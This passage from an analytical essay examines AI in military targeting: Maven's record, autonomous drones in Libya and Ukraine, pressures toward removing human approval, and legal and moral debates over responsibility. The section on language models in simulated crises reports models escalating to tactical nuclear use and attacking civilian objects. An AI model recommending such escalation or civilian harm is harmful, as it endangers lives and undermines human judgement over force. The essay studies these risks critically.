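Other changes could explain the increase. In 2017 Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened these rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also made more use of private contractors. US strikes had already more than doubled between 2016 and 2017, and most of the 2017 strikes came before Maven arrived. The two-year "before" period includes several months under the looser rules, so it is a poor baseline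 for measuring the effect of either Maven or the rule change.

Maven's early history in Somalia makes it even less likely to have caused an immediate increase. Kraus reports that the special forces there found the software useless and disconnected it. Manson writes that it "may as well have been in a closet". Operators later found that it could sometimes help them detect people and vehicles, but nobody has published when they began to rely on it or in which strikes. A monthly count of strikes, matched with records of when the software was running, would be much more informative than a simple comparison of the periods before and after December 2017.

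The casualty data have limitations too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* says the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. A change in who collected the reports could have affected the death counts. The official figures are no better. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia.

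Shabibi concludes that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate there. That is fair, but the figures don't show that Maven increased harm either, and The Intercept's article acknowledges that other factors contributed.

### The case that AI protects civilians

AI targeting could improve on the human record without being perfect, because people made terrible targeting mistakes long before Maven. Crootof (2026) compares Minab with the Kabul strike and with a 2015 American strike that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan. The American military counted 1,417 civilian deaths from air strikes in the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, but The New York Times investigated a sample of cases there and in Afghanistan and found hundreds of deaths that the military had not counted.

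*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a 2022 report from the American research organisation CNA, examines where software could help. Its researchers reviewed thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen and sorted them by what had gone wrong. In one incident, a pilot linked information about a threat to the wrong location and attacked civilians and friendly forces. Software that compared the pilot's aim with the threat's reported position might have caught the mistake. Such a review can identify promising uses for AI, but it can't show how often the software would work or what new mistakes it would cause.

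The Kabul strike shows how AI might prevent some targeting mistakes but not others. A member of the Maven team claimed that the ten victims would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. An Air Force investigation found in November 2021 that the video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the missile launch, though a person could easily have missed the child. A program that highlighted children might have prevented the strike. But the crew had followed an aid worker for hours, believing he was preparing a bombing, and recognising his car more accurately would not have changed that belief.

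There is some direct evidence that Maven detects people whom analysts miss. During one early raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Soldiers could use the same ability to find a family sheltering behind a wall or to find someone to shoot. Maven can also display schools and hospitals as protected areas on its map, but only if somebody has entered them, and nobody had effectively done so for the school in Minab.

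Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Kraus quotes a Google engineer who opposed the project: "People always say it will save lives. And they don't really specify how." The engineer was too dismissive, since CNA's researchers and the Maven team have specified several ways, but they haven't shown a measured reduction in civilian deaths. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, also considers many claims about military AI's effectiveness untested.

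### The comparison that would settle it

Maven supported nearly all of the 13,500 American strikes in the war with Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), so there are almost no strikes without it to compare them with. Comparing them with strikes in an earlier war would not isolate the software's effect, because the targets, weapons and rules about acceptable harm would also differ.

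Even a well-designed comparison would need a very large number of strikes, because attacks on the wrong building are uncommon. Suppose one strike in 1,000 hits a protected site by mistake and AI halves this rate. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 47,000 strikes with AI and 47,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A few very deadly attacks can also account for most of the casualties. The United States has accepted that it killed more than 140 civilians in two strikes in Yemen in 2025, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026).

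A test on old target files would be more practical. Investigators could collect files on sites whose true use is now known, including schools and clinics wrongly listed as military sites. They would divide the files at random between analysts with the software and analysts without it, and give both groups the deadlines they would face in war. If AI reduced the share of protected sites that analysts missed from 30% to 15%, about 120 files on protected sites in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The investigators should also count the lawful targets that each group rejected, because a group could miss fewer protected sites just by rejecting more targets of every kind.

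This would measure mistakes per target, but the harm to civilians also depends on the number of strikes. If AI halves the number of mistakes per strike and the force carries out three times as many strikes, total mistakes rise by half. Comparing commanders' plans and orders from before and after the software was introduced could help determine whether it caused the additional strikes.

To judge whether AI reduced mistakes in past strikes or added to them, researchers would need to know which strikes used it, what the software recommended, what the approver checked and who died. The armed forces may not have kept all of these records. In February 2024, American air strikes in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. That month, Central Command's chief technology officer said that machine learning had helped to identify the targets, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian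 casualty, as Airwars reports. But when asked about the use of AI in those strikes, Central Command said it "did not know", according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026).

*US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US forces had carried out at least 104 air strikes there in 2026 by the start of December. But Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

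## Have machines begun to kill without approval, and what pushes armed forces that way?

Weapons that fire without a person approving each shot have existed for more than 40 years. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy began fitting to its ships in 1980, can detect an incoming missile, classify it as a threat and shoot at it unaided. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, puts it in the same class as the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems and Harpy-type drones, because all can select and engage targets under defined conditions.

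The range of targets such a weapon can select from varies widely. A Phalanx selects from objects flying fast towards a ship. Many attack drones in Ukraine follow a vehicle that a pilot has selected. If the reports are right, a few drones have selected their own targets from whatever they found in an area.

### Guns that fire on missiles

A sea-skimming missile comes over a ship's horizon about 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second it arrives in 83 seconds, and at 900 metres a second in 28. Crews therefore decide beforehand when to switch the ship's defensive gun to automatic and what counts as a threat. Few civilian aircraft approach a warship that fast, so the gun has few kinds of target to tell apart.

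An automatic weapon can still select the wrong target. During an Iraqi missile attack in February 1991, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse the missile's radar. Four rounds hit the Missouri. If Paul Scharre's account is right, the Patriot battery that killed an American pilot in April 2003 fired before its crew meant to attack, because it was in auto-fire mode. That would mean a machine killed someone without approval more than 20 years before the drone cases that made headlines. The evidence for these accidents is good because the forces that fired the weapons investigated what happened.

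### Drones that finish an attack a person began

In most AI-guided drone strikes in Ukraine, the pilot finds a vehicle through the drone's camera and marks it on a screen. Software then steers the drone over the last stretch, even if the radio link fails. Russia and Ukraine had used machine vision at scale only in this final stage, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. Manufacturers advertise the equipment and units publish the videos, so there is little doubt about how the system works.

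The software can still kill the wrong people. If smoke hides a tank for a second, the drone may start following a lorry beside it, and a pilot who has lost the link can't steer it back. But a person has at least seen the tank and judged it to be a target.

### Libya in 2020

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported on fighting in Libya a year earlier, when the Tripoli government's forces pursued the commander Khalifa Haftar's retreating convoys. The panel wrote that drones "or" autonomous weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 had hunted the convoys. It said the autonomous weapons had a "fire, forget and find" capability, meaning they could attack without a data link to an operator.

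This is weak evidence of a killing. The panel described what the weapons could do, but didn't identify any attack in which a Kargu-2 had chosen its target, or anyone who had died in one. STM, the manufacturer, said in 2021 that the drone can't attack until an operator presses a button. The company had an interest in saying so, but the panel published nothing that contradicts it.

### The test near Bakhmut

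The Ukrainian case depends on one named witness. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads the drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist about a test two years earlier in which ten quadcopters flew to the front, switched to "Terminator mode" and attacked whatever targets their software found in a set area. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, and reports that the drones cut their communications link. Piloted drones that flew over afterwards found a couple of dead Russian soldiers, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, which summarises an Ars Technica article.

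Kyiv hasn't confirmed the test, and officially it fields no weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. The bodies aren't conclusive evidence either, because artillery and piloted drones were killing soldiers around Chasiv Yar throughout that summer. Unless somebody had filmed the same ground beforehand, we can't rule out that the men died before the swarm arrived. Kokhanovskyy also sells drones, and his promise that "everything will be dead" is hard to reconcile with his colleague Matviyuk's remark that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets.

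However, Kokhanovskyy described a single experiment, not a product in regular use, at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. The test probably took place, but it is much less certain whether it killed anyone.

### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports the Ukrainian finding that nobody was guiding the aircraft to its final target.

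As evidence, Meduza reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Inside the drones, investigators found a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia doesn't sell it in Russia, but resellers do (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*). The computer held pictures of the terrain along the route and unencrypted code for recognising objects. The investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and left it to find something there to hit, such as propane tanks.

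The missing antenna is strong evidence that nobody was flying the drone. It doesn't show that the drone chose its target, since a drone can also follow stored pictures to a fixed point. The evidence that it did choose is the recognition code, which apparently only the Ukrainian side has examined. Officials showed reporters the wreckage of two such drones, but the newspaper's article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed people. Even so, this case is far stronger than Libya or Bakhmut, because it has physical evidence, a date and named victims.

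An AI-guided Russian drone that killed three civilians in Ukraine hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) tells the story in a way that could suggest the drone selected its victims. The software flew badly, as human pilots sometimes do, rather than mistaking the three people for propane tanks. A pilot watching through the camera might have cleared the wall, or seen people sheltering and turned away.

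Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". They also selected a petrol station in a city. Petrol stations are normally civilian objects, so better target recognition would not have made the attack lawful.

Ukraine says Russia has been testing these drones over Zaporizhzhia since May. Mykhailo Fedorov said in July that Ukraine was testing software in occupied Crimea that selects its own targets. By late August nobody had reported any deaths there.

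### How jamming favours autonomy

A pilot needs a radio link to receive pictures from the drone and send commands back. A jammer blocks the link with radio noise, most easily near the target, where the jammer is close and the pilot is far away. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the success rate of Ukrainian drones from between 10% and 20% to between 70% and 80%. A unit that used about seven drones for each hit would then need one or two.

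That gain comes from steering a drone towards a target that a person has chosen. If jamming cuts the link earlier, before the pilot has found a target, it becomes a reason to let the drone choose one. The drone can then turn back, fly to stored coordinates or search for a target by itself. ARI regards lost communications as the strongest operational case for autonomy, but points out that nobody can call the weapon back then.

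Both armies also get around jamming by flying drones that unreel a thin optical cable, which carries the pilot's commands without radio. The cable adds weight, snags on trees and limits the drone's range, often to between 10 and 20 kilometres. Within that range, a force can use drones despite jamming and still have people approve the strikes.

### Speed, volume and cost

McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that jamming and other battlefield incentives will push humans out of targeting decisions entirely.

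A rival's speed is another pressure to remove human approval. Two artillery batteries might detect each other at the same moment. If one fires after 5 seconds and the other waits 60 seconds for an officer's approval, shells that take 40 seconds to land will reach the slower battery 15 seconds before it fires. Each side may then automate, even if both would prefer that neither did. Small Wars Journal predicts the same reaction to autonomous swarms, and a risk of rapid escalation that it compares to a "flash crash", a sudden market collapse driven by trading programs. The pressure is weaker for targets that can't move or shoot back, such as factories, because an hour's review doesn't risk losing the target.

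The number of possible targets also matters. Suppose sensors find 120 an hour and staff can properly review 100. After an eight-hour shift, 160 are waiting. The force can hire more reviewers, ignore some targets, spend less time on each, or let software approve those it rates as certain. At first, the software would need to approve only one in six. If the sensors then found 240 an hour and staff still reviewed 100, it would have to approve the other 140, or 58%. Software could therefore come to approve most strikes without anyone deciding that it should. The US Army's goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour is one response to this growing flow.

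Drone pilots are also expensive. Each one needs training, usually flies one aircraft at a time and may be killed, since each army hunts the other's pilots. A force can copy targeting software onto another cheap computer for almost nothing. Writing the software is becoming cheaper too. According to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a Russian group that was using its coding tool, Claude Code, to develop a fully autonomous swarm of attack drones.

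### Skills that fade

People get worse at tasks they no longer practise. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but many struggled to track their position without the flight computer or to recognise that an instrument had failed.

Bowel screening is closer to an image analyst's work. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined it at four Polish centres where doctors had started using AI to spot growths. The doctors found growths in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

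If analysts decline in the same way, turning off the targeting software becomes riskier every year. A comparison between analysts and software would also increasingly favour the software, even if it hadn't improved.

### The Pentagon's plans for AI agents

Pentagon leaders are adding to the pressure. In a January 2026 AI strategy, Pete Hegseth called for adoption at "wartime speed". One of the strategy's projects, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". An agent is a program that carries out a series of steps on its own, including using other software. ARI argues that the Pentagon now treats AI as a race in which delay is worse than unresolved safety and oversight problems.

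The strategy presents these agents as support for human decisions, but an agent could do most of the work in the targeting cycle and still leave the final decision to an officer. It might send a drone to look at a suspected workshop, open a target folder, search the no-strike list, compare weapons and draft the order. Today, analysts, weaponeers and lawyers do this work and can object along the way. If an agent did it in two minutes, the officer who signed the order might be the first person to think about the target.

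### Why armed forces hold back

Poor recognition is the most practical reason for caution. ARI explains that software trained on aerial pictures of Houston would do badly with pictures of Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. Enemies also disguise themselves. In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre describes a test in which eight US Marines tried to approach a robot trained to detect people walking. Two somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The robot detected none of the eight. Today's software is much better, but armies can't know in advance which disguises it will miss.

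Commanders also fear hitting their own troops. Russian and Ukrainian soldiers use many of the same vehicles and may be only a few hundred metres apart. A drone can limit its search to a marked area, but somebody must be sure that no friendly soldiers are inside it. It is easiest to be sure of this far behind the enemy's front, where radio links are also weakest. Both factors favour using autonomous drones deep in enemy territory, where more civilians live.

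Commanders also have practical reasons to want control. Once a swarm has cut its communications link, a commander can't tell it to spare a bridge the brigade needs the next day. InternetUA reports that a Ukrainian commander said his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people always make the key decisions.

The law adds to this caution because a commander must be able to foresee whom an attack may harm, which becomes harder the longer and more widely a drone searches. But fear of prosecution restrains people only if somebody can find out what happened, and Small Wars Journal warns that a drone without a link may leave no operator's log or video. Official policy can also be hard to reconcile with practice. The same article says that Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of intercepting a target, but Meduza reports that AI is used most widely at that stage.

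### What people in nine countries accept

Public opinion restrains the use of autonomous weapons less than their opponents might hope. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online in January 2026, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan, Britain, Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Finland. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7.

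| Role of the AI | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Provides analysis | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies possible targets for future air strikes |
| Recommends, and a person decides | Suggests safe evacuation routes | Suggests attack options during combat |
| Acts alone | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield |

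In every country, people on average rated the non-lethal uses higher than the lethal ones, and rated the system that destroys enemy units by itself lowest. But that system's average rating fell below 4, the scale's midpoint, only in the United Kingdom (3.89).

The wording probably raised support, because the question described a "defense system". In a 2021 Ipsos survey of people in 28 countries, 61% opposed using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The new survey took place a month before the war with Iran and the strike on the school in Minab, and it did not cover Ukraine, Russia or Israel.

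Support depended most on what people thought of AI in general. In the statistical model, each extra point of belief in AI's benefits was associated with 0.45 points more support across the six uses, and each extra point of hawkishness with 0.17. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to overall support, though it predicted lower support for the autonomous lethal system. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation.

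People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that these people may think their country can't do without such a powerful technology. Alternatively, some respondents may give high ratings to whatever a survey asks about. This would also help explain another unexpected result, that people with more confidence in international rules were more supportive.

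The fear of falling behind rivals can weaken both military caution and public resistance to autonomous weapons. In survey experiments that Michael Horowitz published in 2016, Americans were more willing to support these weapons if they thought other countries were developing them.

### Does cheap prediction make human judgement more valuable?

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that AI makes people more important in war. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means using known information to infer what is missing, such as whether a building is a drone workshop. Judgement means deciding what matters and how much. When a product becomes cheaper, demand rises for whatever people use with it, as cheaper printers increase demand for ink. By the same reasoning, AI should increase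 demand for good data and judgement by making prediction easier.

Suppose that destroying a workshop is worth B, that hitting a clinic by mistake does harm L, and that p is the probability that the building is a workshop. On this crude reckoning, the strike is worthwhile only if

p × B > (1 − p) × L, which is the same as p > L ÷ (B + L)

The force should require 90% certainty if the harm is nine times the benefit, and 99% if it is 99 times the benefit. Software can estimate the probability p, but the benefit B and the harm L depend on what the force is trying to achieve and what it refuses to do. When analysts needed a week to investigate each building, somebody had to weigh B against L once a week, but if software supplies a new p every minute, somebody has to do so every minute.

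Goldfarb and Lindsay accept full automation for tasks with reliable data and a clear objective, such as shooting down missiles. They expect most tasks in war to lack one or both, partly because enemies will try to corrupt the data.

Even if their economics is right, armed forces may still stop having a person approve each strike. If officers' judgement is valuable and scarce, a force has good reason to use as little of it as possible on each strike. A commander could set the threshold at 90% once and apply it to every building in a city. The commander would have used judgement to choose the threshold, but not to decide whether to strike a particular workshop next to a clinic. Lavender's cut-off worked in roughly this way for people.

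Software can also learn to predict judgement. A program trained on 10,000 approved and rejected target files could estimate what a commander would decide, and that estimate could be used instead of asking the commander. The program would learn equally from decisions that took officers 20 seconds and those that took an hour. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before the current language models, which will recommend an action even if nobody has specified B and L.

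Goldfarb and Lindsay are probably right about what a well-run force would do. But a force will invest in better judgement only if it notices the damage bad judgement does, and armed forces that don't investigate whom they have killed will miss much of it.

### Language models in simulated crises

Several researchers have tested what language models recommend when force is an option. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, the models chose from actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the 21 games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type intended for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever gave in, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained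 in open-ended games but escalated sharply in games with a deadline.

Toby Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) is closer to ordinary targeting. In its 90 simulated crises, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose what to attack. All three attacked civilian objects. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 such attacks per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The models also accepted more civilian harm as a crisis went on.

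Benjamin Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama 3.1 model recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

These results apply only partly to real command. Payne's games had no human players for comparison, and people use nuclear weapons more freely in a game, where nobody dies. When Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, the models and experts broadly agreed but differed considerably on particular actions. The models in all these studies are now out of date, and newer ones may be more or less aggressive. A real headquarters would have other advisers, and no government is known to let a language model order a nuclear strike.

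The differences between models, and GPT-5.2's reaction to a deadline, are more relevant to targeting than the 95% figure. Real commanders often face deadlines. If an officer asks a model whether to strike now or wait, the answer may depend on which company supplied the model or whether the question mentions a time limit. Armed forces could measure this before relying on such advice by giving several models the same past cases, changing only the wording, and counting how often the recommendation changes.

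## Is it wrong to let a machine choose, and who answers for its mistakes?

Nobody was flying the Russian drone that killed Tetiana Bubynets and two men in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. If the Ukrainian investigators are right, an operator sent it to a petrol station and left its software to choose a target. The operator didn't choose those three people, and the programmers probably didn't know of them. About twenty years earlier, philosophers were already arguing about who deserves the blame for such deaths.

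### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, named the problem in 2004, using peaceful examples. In one, a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Matthias argues that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose to act differently. By that test, nobody is responsible for the lift's mistake.

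In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies the idea to war. He imagines an intelligent aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. With Matthias's condition added as the second step, the argument runs as follows.

1. A war is just only if somebody can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths in it.
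2. People can fairly bear responsibility only for what they control.
3. Neither the programmers nor the commander control which targets a sufficiently autonomous weapon attacks.
4. The weapon can't bear responsibility either, because punishment means nothing to a machine that can't suffer.
5. So nobody can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
6. So it is wrong to use such a weapon.

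Sparrow defends the first premise partly as a matter of respect. He argues that killing people when nobody will answer for it means treating them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The premise also matters for a practical reason, because courts can't deter war crimes if there is nobody to prosecute.

The third premise is the weakest when applied to today's weapons. Sparrow is writing about a machine that acts for its own reasons. He concedes that if a weapon is merely unpredictable, its commander may be responsible for its mistakes, as with artillery shells that land off target. A drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank is much more like a stray shell than a disobedient soldier. If its software stopped learning before launch, testers can measure how often it makes that mistake, and a commander who launches it knowing the rate has chosen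 to accept that risk. Matthias objects, correctly, that a success rate doesn't determine who is responsible for a particular failure, but the commander still controlled the decision to take the risk.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply to Sparrow, rejects the idea that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle. It objects that Sparrow treats the machine as making real decisions without being responsible for them. But Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers shows that someone can make real decisions without being fully responsible for them. A ten-year-old with a rifle decides whom to shoot, the adult who sent him doesn't control each shot, and it would be wrong to punish the child as we would an adult.

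The comparison also suggests a way to close the gap. Using children under 15 as soldiers is itself a war crime, for which the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga in 2012. The court could convict him without proof that he controlled what each child did. States could similarly make it a crime to release a weapon that nobody can adequately control.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest a "blank check", by which a person of high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. Relatives of the dead would then know who was responsible, and the arrangement might be enough to justify an apology, a resignation or compensation. It is a weaker basis for prison, because agreeing to take responsibility for a killing does not make someone guilty of murder.

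People sometimes accept responsibility for more than they controlled. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. His snipers and a machine-gun team both reported enemy movement, he authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location, hurting two Rangers. Although others had supplied the information, he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own. He could also explain why he had believed the reports.

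### Four defendants for one strike

Courts ask narrower questions than philosophers do. Suppose targeting software marks a bakery as a drone workshop because trucks arrive there every night. An officer looks at the file for 20 seconds and approves a strike, which kills 12 bakers.

The officer is the most obvious person to prosecute first. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor would have to prove that the officer intended to attack civilians or a civilian building. An officer who honestly believed the bakery was a workshop had no such intention, even if the belief was careless. In 2003, however, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that recklessness could be enough. Under that standard, the 20 seconds would matter if the prosecutor could also show that the officer knew the software was often wrong.

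National military law can punish ordinary negligence, but such cases often end without a trial. After American forces attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military disciplined 16 people and charged none of them with a crime. Joseph Votel, then head of Central Command, said that people usually reserve the term "war crime" for intentional acts.

A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes that he knew, or should have known, his subordinates were committing. In a 2013 report, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked whether commanders would understand an autonomous weapon's programming well enough for this rule to apply. The bakery case raises a more basic problem, because the rule requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. Software can't commit crimes, and the officer didn't commit one if the mistake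 was honest.

The prosecutor would therefore have to rely on the commander's own orders. Suppose the commander had approved a list of 1,000 people, knowing that only 90% of such names were right. He would know that about 100 of them were civilians, but not which ones. Under the Rome Statute, people intend a result if they know it will follow in the ordinary course of events. His lawyers would answer that every order was to attack a fighter and that the civilians died by mistake. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that international criminal law ties intent to a specific attack. He thinks a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if his weapon kills in a way that couldn't be foreseen while nobody can observe it. No international court appears to have ruled on a target list made by software.

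The case against the software supplier is even harder to make. The International Criminal Court can try people but not companies, and an executive is an accomplice under its statute only if he meant to help the crime happen. Selling software that makes mistakes falls far short of that. In a civil claim, the bakers' families might need to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the deaths. But Heyns warns that so many people contribute to such a weapon that no one may understand how its parts interact, and that victims would have to sue in a foreign country, which they often could not afford. The supplier could also say that it had warned the army about false positives. In Sparrow's view, a buyer who uses a weapon despite such a warning takes over the responsibility.

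American courts have already rejected a similar claim. Families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and the companies that built the Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because US law exempts combat activities from such suits.

The claim against the state is the easiest to prove, since a state is responsible for what its armed forces do even if no individual is guilty. The families' lawyers would have to show that the army broke a rule, for instance by failing to take feasible steps to check the building. The army might argue that it had no time. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) rejects that excuse when a force created the time pressure itself by choosing a faster method. That seems right for a bakery, since the army can wait a day to check it, but less so for a missile launcher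 about to fire.

It is hard to find a court that can hear a claim against a state. States generally have immunity in each other's courts, and the International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran did sue the United States there over Flight 655. They settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability.

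All four cases depend on records. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, argues that accountability begins with choosing the training data and testing the software, and wants armed forces to document decisions so that independent reviewers can trace them. The family of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, the student killed in Iraq in 2024, can't begin to trace responsibility for his death, because Central Command says it doesn't know whether AI was used in the strike.

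Much of this legal gap predates AI, since honest mistakes by people usually go unpunished too. Software can widen it by dividing the relevant knowledge among people, so that each can truthfully say they lacked part of it. The officer who saw the bakery didn't know the cut-off, which was set by an analyst who never saw the bakery.

### The dignity objection

Heyns also asked whether autonomous weapons would be wrong even if they obeyed the law and saved lives overall. He argued that a human being has to make any decision to kill and bear the moral burden of each life taken. "Machines lack morality and mortality," he wrote, so they should not have power over life and death. This objection applies to killing enemy soldiers as well as civilians. In later work he added that a person facing a machine can't hope to appeal to the enemy's humanity.

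But neither can a soldier under an artillery barrage. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow, argues that there is no real moral difference between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, agree that critics have struggled to explain the difference, but propose that soldiers give permission to be attacked only to other people, who can understand what a life is worth. This objection applies better to landmines than to artillery, because a person decides to shell a trench but nobody chooses who steps on a mine.

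Heyns called his objection "overriding", so it would apply even if machines killed fewer civilians than soldiers did. If soldiers would kill ten civilians in a series of attacks and machines would kill five, he would have to accept the five extra deaths. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, thinks it ethically problematic to reject the machines in such a case, because it makes no difference to a dead civilian what kind of error killed him.

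He answers that people sometimes do better than the law requires. George Orwell wrote that in the Spanish Civil War he didn't shoot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench and holding up his trousers, though the man was a lawful target. Heller replies that sparing lawful targets can make war less humane, presumably because the soldier might have killed someone the next day. Nobody knows how often soldiers show this kind of mercy or what happens as a result.

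### When killing becomes routine

Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, worry less about the moment of death than about what systematic killing does to everyone involved. They draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 identified three processes that weaken people's inhibitions against violence. Authorisation lets people leave moral judgement to their superiors. Routinisation breaks the killing into small tasks, so people stop less often to ask whether it is right. Dehumanisation leads people to see the victims as less than human.

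Renic and Schwarz find this pattern in the Boer War, when British commanders measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded, and in the body counts of Vietnam. They also find it in the American drone campaigns, where, according to an intelligence source, analysts called a target a "selector" instead of using his name. Barack Obama, who expanded those campaigns as president, later said that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy". Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons would intensify all three processes, since people tend to defer to the machine and the software represents its targets only as patterns in data.

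Renic and Schwarz's history shows that organised killing can wear down restraint, but none of these campaigns used autonomous weapons. Systems such as no-strike lists and legal reviews can also support restraint, and Renic and Schwarz accept that not every systematic approach to war is a problem. Their work establishes a risk, but its size would depend on how a force used autonomous weapons.

*Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) adds the idea of moral deskilling, the loss of moral judgement through lack of practice. There is evidence that pilots and doctors lose technical skills this way. It is reasonable to guess that officers lose moral judgement too, but nobody seems to have tested this.

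### Soldiers without fear or anger

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known case for the other side. *War criminality* (2022), a paper by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for limits on these weapons, quotes Paul Scharre's summary of Arkin's view. Arkin's robots would never break the laws of war, seek revenge or get scared, and could "turn killing off in an instant" once it was no longer lawful. He has proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned attack against the law and block unlawful ones.

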